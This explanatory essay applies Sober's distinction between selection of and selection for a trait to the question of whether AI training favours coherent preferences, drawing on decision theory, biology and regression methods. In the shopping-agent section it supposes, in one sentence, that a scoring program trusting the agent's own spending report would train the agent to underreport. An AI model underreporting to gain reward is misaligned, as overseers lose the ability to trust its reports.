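# Is coherence selected for in AI development, or only carried along?

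## What do "selection of" and "selection for" mean, and what is a coherent agent?

Selection can make a trait more common either because the trait helps its bearers get selected or because it merely accompanies another trait that does. Philosophers of biology say there is *selection of* the trait in both cases, but *selection for* it only when having the trait is a cause of being selected. The distinction applies to any process that keeps some things and drops others, including AI development, in which companies train many versions of a system, score them and carry a few forward. Coherence is one trait that may spread this way. An agent is coherent, roughly, when its preferences are consistent enough to fit on a single scale of value.

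The philosopher Elliott Sober explained "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A closed cylinder contains a stack of discs with round holes, which are wide in the top disc and narrower in each disc below. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sorts them by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also share a colour, and the smallest are green in the book's version, as Luque recounts in *From Toys to Games* (2016). "The green ones" and "the small ones" both correctly describe the balls that reached the bottom, but only size explains why they got there, because whether a ball fits through a hole depends only on its width. A large green ball would have stayed up. So there was selection of green balls, but selection for small size. Sober used the same example in a book chapter that year, which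 the blog Hodges' Model (2017) quotes. The smallest balls are black in that version, but they reach the bottom for the same reason.

The definition behind the example is causal. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, repeats it from the book: there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection of a trait when individuals with it are on average fitter (better able to survive and reproduce) than individuals without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. Selection for a trait is also comparative, since a trait can only help its bearers relative to the alternatives actually present. If all the balls were the same size, there would be no selection for smallness, however narrow the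 holes. Similarly, a trait that every AI system in a batch has to the same degree cannot explain why developers kept one of them and dropped the rest.

The standard biological example is the heart. Suppose that some members of a population have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the others have none. After some generations, every member has a heart. Pumping and thumping are now both universal, but only pumping kept the animals alive. To show this, Sober suggests separating the two effects by asking how an animal would fare if its heart thumped without pumping, and how it would fare if its heart pumped silently.

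In the original population, exactly the same animals pump and thump, which makes the two traits *locally coextensive*. As Sober notes in *Fitness and Natural Selection* (2024), such traits must have the same fitness even if only one of them is useful, so we cannot tell them apart by counting survivors. On Sober's reading, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that there is any fact about which trait was selected for. *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, treats the distinction as one that observers supply. The causal definition makes sense only if both views are wrong.

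A useless trait can spread along with a useful one through pleiotropy or genetic linkage. In *pleiotropy*, a single gene has two effects on the organism. If one effect is an advantage, the gene spreads, and so does the other effect, even when it is neutral or harmful. In *genetic linkage*, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both. Selection for one then spreads the other too, a process geneticists call hitchhiking. We can use *hitchhiking trait* for both cases, to mean a trait that spreads only because it is correlated with one that is selected for.

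A trait that is only carried along can be harmful. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes experiments by Harano and colleagues on the flour beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus*. Males with enlarged mandibles fight better and so mate more. Their genes also give them smaller abdomens, which don't help them fight. Small abdomens do well among males because they come with large mandibles, but the males' female relatives also have smaller abdomens and so can carry fewer eggs.

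We cannot safely infer selection for a trait from a rise in its frequency, or a rise in its frequency from selection for it. Jeler revisits Sober's example of a population with two types, one better at resisting predators and the other better at resisting disease. The two advantages cancel exactly, so neither type becomes more common. Yet there is selection for both kinds of resistance, since each type would lose ground without its own advantage. Similarly, a rise in coherence from one generation of AI models to the next would not show that there had been selection for coherence, and the lack of a rise would not show that there had been none.

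### Coherent preferences

Decision theorists call an agent coherent if its ranking of options meets a short set of conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two of them.

*Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options. It ranks the first at least as high as the second, or the second at least as high as the first, or both, in which case it is indifferent between them. Indifference is different from a gap in the agent's preferences, where it has no ranking of the two options at all. The encyclopedia's example of a hard comparison is between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that a sensible agent must have a view. Whether preferences must be complete depends largely on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions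 to choose, which makes them complete whenever the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgement about every pair. The same disagreement applies to language models, because a model made to answer "A or B" will produce one of the two letters whether or not it has made anything like a judgement.

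*Transitivity* means that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A. Some philosophers question even this requirement. A buyer might compare two cars by speed, the second car with a third by safety, and the third with the first by looks, and these philosophers see no reason why the three verdicts should be transitive. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, and that if a comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the car should include the change.

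The remaining conditions concern risk. *Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who would rather go to Cardiff than to Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads. *Continuity* rules out infinite gaps in value. If Bangkok lies between Amsterdam and Cardiff in the agent's ranking, there must be some odds at which a gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff is as good as Bangkok for certain.

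In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what these four conditions amount to. Call any option with known chances of various outcomes a lottery. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms exactly when it is possible to assign each outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, its utility, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

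Here p₁ is the chance that lottery L yields outcome o₁, and so on. The encyclopedia's holiday example shows how the utilities are assigned. Amsterdam, the worst of the three destinations, gets a utility of 0, and Cardiff, the best, gets 1. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then the utility of Bangkok is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way from worst to best.

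Coherent preferences are preferences that satisfy these axioms, and a coherent agent is one that has them. The theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences, so the agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility. Coherent preferences also need not be good. An agent that wanted only paper clips, and always wanted more, could pass every test above.

Why would anyone think an agent *ought* to be coherent? The best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own lights. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works one through with three job contracts:

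- Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year.
- Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- Contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate chooses by prestige when the difference in pay is small and by pay when it is large. So they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which makes their preferences circular.

The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and the candidate, who prefers C by more than that, pays. The dean then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and finally B with A for a third $20. The candidate pays both times. They now have the contract they started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. If they had refused every offer, they would have the same contract and all of their money. Accepting all three was therefore a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy does better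 in at least one case and never does worse.

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance would not fall for this version, because they can reason backwards from the last offer. At the third offer they would pay to get back to A, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 less. They would rather stop at C, so they make the first trade and refuse the second. They finish with a contract they prefer to the original, at a cost of $20.

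Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the dean begins by offering to let the candidate keep A for a fee, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if they refuse that too, C in exchange for A, also at no charge. Reasoning backwards again, the candidate sees that they would accept C at the last step, since they prefer C to A. They would therefore accept B at the step before, since they prefer B to C. Refusing to pay now thus means ending up with B, and they prefer A to B by more than the fee. This time, foresight leads them to pay for a contract that they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

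Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this sort for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a nearly compelling one for continuity. These arguments are about what is rational, not about whether an AI system in training ever encounters anything like the dean, or whether avoiding such losses would push it towards coherence.

### The filters in AI development

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and before the model reaches users it goes through several steps that act as *filters*. Each filter keeps, strengthens or discards models, or parts of models, according to something it measures.

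- **Gradient updates on a training loss.** An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further updates make the kinds of output that scored well more likely.
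- **Choice among checkpoints.** Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training, compare them on a set of tests and carry on with the one they like best.
- **Release decisions.** A company looks at a finished model's abilities, safety results and running costs, and decides whether to put it out, rework it or shelve it.
- **Adoption by users.** People and businesses choose among the models on offer, and their choices influence which lines of models get money for a successor.

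Choosing a checkpoint is much like shaking the cylinder, because the candidates already exist and only some of them pass the tests, which don't change them. A gradient update is much less like it, because there is only one model, nothing is discarded, and the update changes the model itself. Luque objects to picturing selection as a sieve even in biology. In one example, ten healthy birds reach an island with plenty of food, and one pair can digest it twice as fast as the rest, which gives that pair more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring, but the fast pair's genes take up a growing share of the population, so there is selection for fast digestion even though no line dies out.

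Luque's objection is a good reason to say that a filter can strengthen things as well as discard them. A gradient update still differs from selection in a breeding population because nothing is copied, but the same causal question applies. We can ask whether the weights moved as they did in a given update because the model's coherence, or whatever in the network produces it, lowered the loss or raised the reward.

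Luque also built an animated game in place of Sober's toy. Blue and red balls of equal size multiply on a screen. In each generation, every blue ball makes two copies of itself and every red ball makes one, so after seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red. In this game there is selection for being blue, whereas colour made no difference in Sober's toy because of how the cylinder worked. The same trait could likewise be a cause at one stage of AI development and only carried along at another. Much of what the five filters measure is *task performance*, how well a system does on the work that the filter scores. When coherent systems pass these filters, their coherence may have helped them pass, as size did for the balls in Sober's toy, or it may only have been carried along, as colour was.

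## Can selection favour one of two traits that always occur together?

In Sober's toy, the green balls are exactly the small ones, but the toy sorts by size. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that the theory of natural selection can distinguish in this way between traits that always occur together in nature. If the problem also applied to AI training, we could not sensibly ask whether training selects for coherence when the coherent models are exactly the high-scoring ones.

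### The argument from counterfactuals

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) uses the example of frogs that snap at flies. Where frogs live, the small black things that move past are usually flies, so snapping at flies and snapping at moving black dots bring in the same meals and lead to the same number of offspring. Selection of frogs that do one is also selection of frogs that do the other. But selection for one is not necessarily selection for the other, which makes "selection for" what philosophers call *intensional*. Belief is intensional too. Someone can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening star, although both names refer to the same planet.

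As Sober describes it, the book's argument is about any two locally coextensive traits, T and T*. The argument relies on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true. Roughly, if the traits had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection has intentions, or if there are laws about selection-for.
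3. Natural selection has no mind, and so no intentions.
4. There are no laws about selection-for.

The conclusion is that there was no selection for T without selection for T*.

Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market to show what a mind would add to selection. The zinnias that sell best also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price. Her plans determine this, because she would breed zinnias with short roots if those began to sell for more. Nature has no plans that could determine which of two linked traits is selected for.

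Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue against general laws of selection because whether a trait helps depends on the circumstances. Being big, for example, is not better in general than being small, and there are many creatures of both kinds. In a passage that Sober quotes, Fodor compares this with getting rich. People get rich through inheritance, luck or highway robbery, so he doubts that there could be a general theory of how to do it. Biologists can still trace how white fur helped particular polar bears hide in the snow. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that natural history and think there is no general theory beyond it.

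### Sober's reply

Sober agrees that selection-for requires counterfactuals and that natural selection has no mind. He disputes the rest of the argument with a model of the sex ratio that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose that animals mate at random, that each offspring has one mother and one father, and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. For example, if 60 males and 40 females have 120 young between them, the average male has two and the average female has three. A parent can therefore expect more grandchildren from a daughter than from a son. If the numbers of males and females were reversed, parents of sons would have the advantage.

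The model supports counterfactuals without assuming that nature plans anything. Sober thinks the model is a mathematical truth, since its result follows from the stated conditions. If laws must be empirical, the model is not a law, and counterfactuals about selection can be true without either a mind or a law. If laws can be mathematical, the model is a law about selection-for, so at least one such law exists. The argument fails either way, but a different premise is false in each case.

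Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that laws of evolution would be impossibly complicated. The law of gravity involves only masses and distances, whereas a law of fitness would have to cover every kind of creature and environment, and Central Park alone has more than ten thousand species. This is a good reason to doubt that one law could cover every trait, but it doesn't affect Fisher's model, which applies to any species that meets its conditions. Sober also isn't looking for a single law. Physicists have separate laws for gravity and electrical force, and use the same equation to work out how either force moves an object. Biologists similarly have separate models of what produces selection for an even sex ratio or for altruism, and general principles about the effects of selection.

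Sober's other reply is that selection-for is a causal relation, so we can look for it as we look for other causes. He borrows an example of how to do this from his opponents. If whiskey on ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking whiskey without ice and then iced water without whiskey. Geneticists can do the same with two genes that always occur together by disabling, or "knocking out", one gene, then the other, then both, and comparing how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

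In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini insist that they never denied that there is a fact about which trait causes success, and they call denying this "preposterous". They object that natural selection, unlike scientists, can't run experiments. They say it can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, which are identical when two traits always occur together.

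But a process can be affected by a cause without detecting it. Only size affects which balls get through the holes in Sober's toy, although nothing in the toy tests whether size is the cause. Sober points out that Fodor conceded this about a similar device in an earlier article, where he wrote that the device's structure makes the counterfactuals true, with no need for laws of selection. Sober asks why nature could not also contain such mechanisms, which would be a third option besides minds and laws.

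Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raise a more serious objection to the definition. They say that if "there is selection for T" just means that T causes reproductive success, then the fact that T causes success can't explain why there is selection for T, just as being a bachelor can't explain why John is an unmarried man. Sober accepts that selection for T and T's causing success are the same thing. But biologists usually want to explain why a trait became common, and it is not true by definition that hearts became common because pumping blood kept animals alive. Hearts might have spread by chance, or because of a linked gene.

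Sober's reply is therefore right on the main point: there can be selection for just one of two traits that always occur together, when only one of them affects success. It is more debatable whether biologists have a general theory of adaptation, but we don't need one to ask what a particular filter in AI development responds to.

### An ambiguity in "selection"

The philosopher Tim Lewens, in *The Natures of Selection* (2010), objects that Sober's account of selection is ambiguous. Sometimes Sober equates selection with differences in fitness, and sometimes with selection for particular properties. In one of Sober's examples, a population undergoes selection for resistance to predators and for resistance to disease, but has no differences in fitness because the two advantages cancel out.

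Jeler defends the definition based on traits and gives a real example from Candolin's experiments on the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an aquatic insect. Males have a wide, claw-like segment, called a pala, on each front leg. When males competed for mates, a large body helped and large palae were a handicap. Larger males also tended to have larger palae, so the two effects cancelled and there was no net selection on pala size. When females chose their mates, they favoured large palae.

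The same trait can thus help in one way and hurt in another. To allow for this, Jeler suggests that the trait need only be a *contributing* cause of success. It can then count as a cause through one route even if its effects through another cancel the benefit.

Lewens's objection doesn't rescue Fodor's argument, because we can say which sense we mean. But the choice affects what counts as evidence about AI. Suppose coherent preferences made a model better at planning purchases but worse at playing inconsistent characters in stories, and a filter scored models on both tasks. Coherent and incoherent models might get the same average score. They would then be equally fit, even though the filter selected for coherence through one task and against it through the other.

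### Two descriptions of the same trait

So far the dispute has been about two separate traits. The question is harder when two phrases might describe the same trait. Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that philosophers were misusing Sober's distinction to choose between compatible descriptions.

Artiga's *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (2011) recounts the example of the polar bear's coat, which is warm and has to be heavy to be warm. The coat would still have spread if it had been warm without being heavy, but not if it had been heavy without being warm. So there was selection for warmth but only selection of weight.

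The same test seems to give an absurd result for "warm" and "fitness-enhancing": that there was selection for enhancing fitness but not for warmth. A warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, whereas a coat that enhanced fitness in some other way would have. Goode and Griffiths think the mistake is to treat the two properties as alternatives, because being warm is how the coat enhances fitness, much as being red is a way of being coloured. If a machine let only red balls through, nobody would need to decide whether there was selection for being red or for being coloured.

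Several philosophers had used Sober's distinction to argue that a frog's brain represents flies, or food, and not moving black dots. Goode and Griffiths replied that there was no need to choose between these descriptions. A population geneticist can say that the frog detects fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving dots.

Artiga thinks that Goode and Griffiths were wrong about this, and proposes testing whether two properties are really at different levels by asking whether one could occur without the other. A ball can't be red without being coloured, so the red but colourless ball that the comparison would require can't exist. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, or enhance fitness without being warm. Being a fly, being food and being a moving black dot can also occur without one another, so they are separate properties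 and not merely different descriptions.

Artiga nevertheless rejects the argument about frogs, because all of these properties helped cause the frogs' success. The frogs did well because the moving dots were flies and the flies were nutritious. If any of this had been false, the frogs would probably have died out or evolved another way of hunting. Sober's counterfactuals can be used to distinguish causes from properties that merely accompany them, but not to determine which of several real causes the frog's brain represents.

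The test is useful, but "fitness-enhancing" is an awkward example. Artiga admits that philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness is. More importantly, "fitness-enhancing" describes the effect of the coat's warmth, not another possible cause. So Goode and Griffiths were right that we don't have to choose between the two, even if their talk of levels doesn't quite explain why.

### Coherence and waste in AI training

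Suppose a developer trains many copies of an AI shopping agent. In each task, the agent has a budget and receives a series of offers. Its reward is the value of the groceries it ends up with plus the money it has left. After training, the copies with coherent preferences are exactly those that waste nothing on the trained tasks, meaning they never pay more than they have to for a result. Did training select for coherent preferences, or for wasting nothing?

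These are different properties by Artiga's test. An agent might have circular preferences between three yachts but never encounter a yacht in training. It could waste nothing on groceries and still lose all its money to a yacht dealer. Another agent might have coherent preferences but enjoy spending money, so it would waste a lot by the developer's measure but nothing by its own. The two properties coincide in this batch, but we can still ask which of them affects the reward.

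The comparison is a little misleading, however, because "wastes nothing on the trained tasks" is close to "fitness-enhancing". It mostly restates what the reward measures. Coherence could still cause reward by preventing waste, just as warmth was a cause of the bear's success. A real rival to coherence would be another way of preventing waste, such as memorising a good response to each type of offer. Perhaps the agents did that, and their coherent preferences played no part.

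Even if we settled this and found the part of the network that prevents waste, we could still disagree about how to describe it. One researcher might call it a ranking of groceries, and another a set of rules for handling offers. If both descriptions fit everything it does, they are compatible, and we can't choose between them by experimenting on rewards. The ranking may be better for summarising what the agent buys, while the rules may be more useful for repairing the agent when it goes wrong.

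The same problem arises if we define coherence narrowly enough. Suppose an agent counts as coherent whenever it makes the choices that would earn the most reward on the trained tasks. Every coherent agent then wastes nothing on those tasks, just as every red ball is coloured, and it makes no sense to ask whether coherence or avoiding waste caused the reward. But if "coherent preferences" also means that the agent will be consistent about yachts, then calling it coherent is partly a prediction about its behaviour outside training. The agent's success with groceries doesn't show that this prediction is true.

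We can't find out what was selected for just by asking the developers, because their intentions don't determine what causes reward. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that asking does work for animal breeders, who wanted more milk or better wool and got curly tails and floppy ears as well. But a developer might want a thrifty agent and write a scoring program that relies on the agent's own report of what it spent. Training would then select for underreporting, even though nobody wanted it.

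People do decide what counts as success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, since someone sieving flour wants the smallest objects and someone panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that the user decides whether large or small objects count as successes, but the sieve sorts by size in both cases. Similarly, the developer decides that cheap groceries earn a high score, but not whether coherence helps an agent get them.

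Many developers won't need to know which of the two traits was selected for. The biologist Richard Lewontin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, describes a minority of evolutionary biologists who are content to show that a characteristic gives an advantage and don't care why. Someone who only wants the best shopping agent can take the same attitude, but not someone who wants to predict what the agent will do with yachts.

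Developers who do want to know have an advantage over biologists, because they can keep the original weights, training data and scoring program, and run the training again with one thing changed. Sober notes that biologists can experiment on living organisms, but that selection in past populations is a historical question. Nobody can give silent hearts to some of the animals in which hearts first spread.

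For example, a developer could make two copies of the shopping agent as it was before training. They would alter one until it had circular preferences between some of the groceries, check that it could still add up prices, and give both copies the same training. If the altered copy earned less reward until training removed the circular preferences, this would be evidence that coherence helped. If it earned just as much and kept them, coherent preferences between those groceries were not needed for reward. The developer could also do as the geneticists did and disable the ranking of groceries alone, then the memorised responses alone, then both.

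Such an experiment could still go wrong. Changing the agent's preferences might also damage its arithmetic. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the developer would need several runs of each kind, which would be expensive with a large model. Some filters are also harder to rerun than others. A developer can repeat gradient updates, reinforcement learning and the choice among checkpoints, but can't rerun last year's market to see whether customers would have chosen a less coherent model.

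## How could coherence be linked to being selected, and how can the links be told apart?

Suppose a company's models become more coherent with each version. At least four causal structures could explain the trend, and only two involve selection for coherence. In this list, an arrow points from cause to effect.

- *Direct test:* coherence → selection
- *Useful coherence:* coherence → task performance → selection
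- *Common cause:* coherence ← general capability → task performance → selection
- *Implicit prior:* pretraining data, or a bias towards simplicity → coherence

With a direct test, the filter measures coherence itself. A developer might ask each checkpoint to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and discard the checkpoints whose choices form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent checkpoint would then be more likely to be kept, even if it were no better at any task.

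Useful coherence helps models do the work that the filter scores, although nobody measures the coherence itself. The shopping agent, for example, might earn more reward because it wasted no money on circular trades.

Both of these are selection for coherence on Sober's definition, which requires only that having the trait causes success. The cause can work through something else, as a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood. Biologists often use a narrower term, "direct selection". *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes a case in which two bodily traits affect how fast an animal feeds, and feeding rate affects fitness. Only feeding rate is under direct selection, although the bodily traits are also causes of fitness. So a biologist could say that there is no direct selection on useful coherence and still agree that there is selection for it in Sober's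 sense.

If coherence and capability have a common cause, coherence is a hitchhiking trait. A larger network or longer training run might make a model better at its tasks and also make its choices more consistent, much as one gene can have two effects on an organism. In that case, coherent models do well, but they would do just as well with the same capability and less coherence.

With an implicit prior, models are coherent for reasons unrelated to the filter. The people who wrote the pretraining text may have had fairly consistent preferences, and a model that learned to imitate them may have picked up that consistency. If every checkpoint is equally coherent as a result, a later filter can't select for coherence.

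What counts as part of the prior depends on which filter we are asking about. Any coherence that pretraining produces is part of the prior for reinforcement learning, which comes later. But pretraining is also a filter, and coherence might have been useful there, for example by helping the model predict what a consistent character would say next.

The structures can also occur together. Svensson describes a "diamond", in which one trait affects two others and both of those affect fitness. Similarly, general capability might improve a model's coherence and its arithmetic, both of which improve its shopping. Coherence would then be selected for, but part of its correlation with success would still come from arithmetic.

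### Separating direct effects from correlations

Biologists often face the same problem with traits such as wing length and body size. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) proposed using multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant.

To apply it to AI, suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints and keeps 20. The *shift* in a trait, s, is its average among the 20 minus its average among all 100. The *direct effect* of the trait, β, is how much a checkpoint's relative chance of being kept goes up when the trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same. The relative chance is the checkpoint's chance divided by the average chance, which is 20% here, so a direct effect of 0.5 means that each extra unit of the trait adds ten percentage points to the chance of being kept.

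The two are related by a short equation:

s = Pβ

Here s and β are lists with one entry for each trait, and P is a table of how much each trait varies and how closely each pair of traits varies together. *Morphology, Performance and Fitness* (Arnold, 1983) explains that s combines a trait's direct effect with the indirect effects of correlated traits, whereas β contains only the direct effect.

Suppose that the developer measures skill and coherence, both in standard deviations, and that the correlation between them is 0.6. The equation then becomes:

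shift in skill = β(skill) + 0.6 × β(coherence)

shift in coherence = 0.6 × β(skill) + β(coherence)

We can now compare a filter that responds only to skill with one that responds only to coherence.

| | Direct effect of skill | Direct effect of coherence | Shift in skill | Shift in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill matters | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Only coherence matters | 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

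Coherence increases by 0.3 standard deviations in both cases. In the first, skill is selected for and coherence is carried along with it, while in the second the reverse is true. A developer who looked only at the shift in coherence could not tell which had happened.

The shift in skill provides the missing information. Solving the two equations for the direct effect of coherence gives:

β(coherence) = (shift in coherence − 0.6 × shift in skill) / (1 − 0.6²)

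This is (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.64 = 0 in the first case, and (0.3 − 0.108) / 0.64 = 0.3 in the second.

Lande and Arnold tried the method on bugs that Arnold had collected on the shores of Lake Michigan after a storm, some dead and some alive. Svensson reports a direct effect of −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for the thorax, the middle section of the body. So a large thorax helped a bug survive, while long wings made survival less likely. But bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, so the change in average thorax size didn't show this advantage. Both effects were unusually strong. A later review of thousands of estimates found an average of 0.16.

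### What the regression can miss

The method fails if two traits are perfectly correlated. Both then shift by the same amount, which is the sum of their direct effects. A shift of 0.3 could mean 0.3 for skill and 0 for coherence, the reverse, or any other pair that sums to 0.3. A correlation of 0.99 is nearly as bad, because it makes the standard error of each direct effect about seven times as large as if the traits were uncorrelated. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, warn about such extreme correlations. With correlations this high, the developer would need an experiment to separate the two traits.

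Leaving a cause unmeasured can also bias the estimates. If the developer in our first case had measured coherence but not skill, the regression would have given coherence a direct effect of 0.3, when the true value was 0. In *The Effect of Unmeasured Confounders*, Walker (2014) studies this kind of bias using simulations in which only some of the relevant traits are measured.

Svensson illustrates the problem with the long-tailed widowbird. Males in good condition might grow longer tails and also attract more mates for some other reason, so a correlation between tail length and number of mates would not show that females respond to tails. In 1982, Malte Andersson showed that they do by cutting some males' tails and gluing extra length onto others, which then attracted more mates.

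The equivalent of good condition in a language model might be the ability to keep track of a long text, which could help the model both give consistent answers and finish long tasks. A developer who measured skill at arithmetic but not this ability might credit coherence with the model's success on long tasks. Because unmeasured traits can mislead in this way, Mitchell-Olds and Shaw suggested treating an estimated direct effect as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) thought that biologists had convincingly identified the traits under selection, and the mechanisms involved, in only a few cases.

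The developer can also make the opposite mistake and control for too much. Arnold divides a trait's effect on fitness into its effect on performance and the effect of performance on fitness. In the example, several bones in a snake's head affect how large an animal it can swallow, which affects how well it survives and reproduces. If the bones affect fitness only through swallowing, we can multiply the two effects to get the total effect.

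Suppose coherence affects which AI models are selected only by improving task performance. One extra standard deviation of coherence improves performance by 0.6 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of performance has an effect of 0.5 on selection. The total effect of coherence on selection is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But if the developer regresses selection on both coherence and performance, the coefficients are 0.5 for performance and 0 for coherence. Coherence seems not to matter, because comparing models with the same performance removes the difference that coherence makes.

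These are also the numbers in the first row of the table, where coherence was only hitchhiking. If "skill" in that row means the score that the filter uses, the row fits useful coherence just as well. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't show whether coherence is one of the causes of the score.

Philosophers and statisticians describe this by saying that performance *screens off* coherence from selection. Among models with equal performance, the coherent ones are no more likely to survive. Screening off can help to separate the causal structures, if we ask about the right variables:

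- If coherent models have an advantage over others with equal performance, the filter may be testing coherence directly. Performance would screen off coherence if it were only useful for the tasks, or only accompanied capability.
- If coherent models perform better than others with equal capability, coherence is probably useful. Capability would screen off coherence from performance if it were the common cause of both.

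The second comparison requires a measure of capability that coherence doesn't affect, and it is not obvious what that would be. Developers usually measure capability by testing how well a model performs, and coherence may have helped with those tests too.

Arnold's division of the problem is still useful because the two parts are often easier to study separately. A biologist can measure in a laboratory how much a snake swallows, even if following its descendants in the wild is impractical. An AI developer could likewise measure whether coherence helps with shopping tasks without knowing how much those tasks will influence a release decision.

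When a trait affects several kinds of performance, Arnold multiplies its effect on each kind by that kind's effect on selection, then adds the results. Suppose that coherence improves performance at shopping by 0.6 and worsens performance at writing stories about inconsistent characters by 0.2, and that each kind of performance has an effect of 0.5 on selection. The total effect of coherence on selection is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A developer who tested only shopping would overestimate it as 0.3.

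Arnold points out that an experiment that destroys a trait and measures the damage tests an artificial range of variation, not the small differences that occur in a natural population. Similarly, a model with no consistent preferences might fail every task, even if the differences in coherence between real checkpoints were too small to affect their scores.

### Is gradient descent selection?

The regression needs a population of models, but gradient descent changes a single model. A commenter on the post *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is selection, since it has no pool of candidates.

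Sober's own account of selection supports this objection. As Luque explains, Sober imagines a school class that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. We could explain why everyone in the class can read at that level by describing how each child learned, or by pointing to the admission rule, which didn't teach anyone to read. Sober thinks natural selection explains in the second way, by changing which individuals are in the population without having to change any of them. Gradient descent is more like teaching the children. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the philosopher Nicholas Shea also lists learning from feedback separately from natural selection, though he thinks both can help determine what counts as success for a system.

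Other writers do treat gradient descent as selection, but they disagree about what the candidates are. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says they are patterns of weights inside the network. A large network starts with many random patterns, and training strengthens those that reduce error and weakens others. In a reply to the sceptical comment, another reader suggests that the candidates are all the small steps training could take next, which compete on how much they would lower the loss. But training calculates the best direction without trying out these steps.

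In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection doesn't require a population. One example is a single combination lock that makes no copies of itself. It has 23 letter wheels, and each wheel spins at random until it shows the right letter, then stays there. At one spin a second, this finds the right phrase in about ten minutes, whereas guessing all 23 letters afresh each time would take around 10²⁵ years.

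Arthur calls this cumulative selection, and gives three conditions for it:

1. The features of a system vary randomly.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. How long a state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

In Arthur's view, gradient descent meets these conditions. Each update uses a random sample of the training data, so the weights vary. Weights change more slowly the closer they are to the best values, so those near the best values last longer. Each update is also small.

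The obvious objection is that gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss rather than varying them at random. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this the crucial difference from natural selection, although it describes training as a form of artificial selection. Arthur replies that breeders also influence how the next generation varies, and we still call breeding selection. But breeders choose among animals that already differ, so the comparison doesn't answer the complaint that gradient descent has no variants to select from.

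Under Arthur's definition, a sieve does not perform cumulative selection, because it produces no new variation. Oddly, this means that choosing once among finished checkpoints would not be cumulative selection, but gradient descent would be. Sober's toy suggests the opposite. The two accounts answer different questions, since Arthur is explaining how complex features build up and Sober is explaining why some members of a population succeed.

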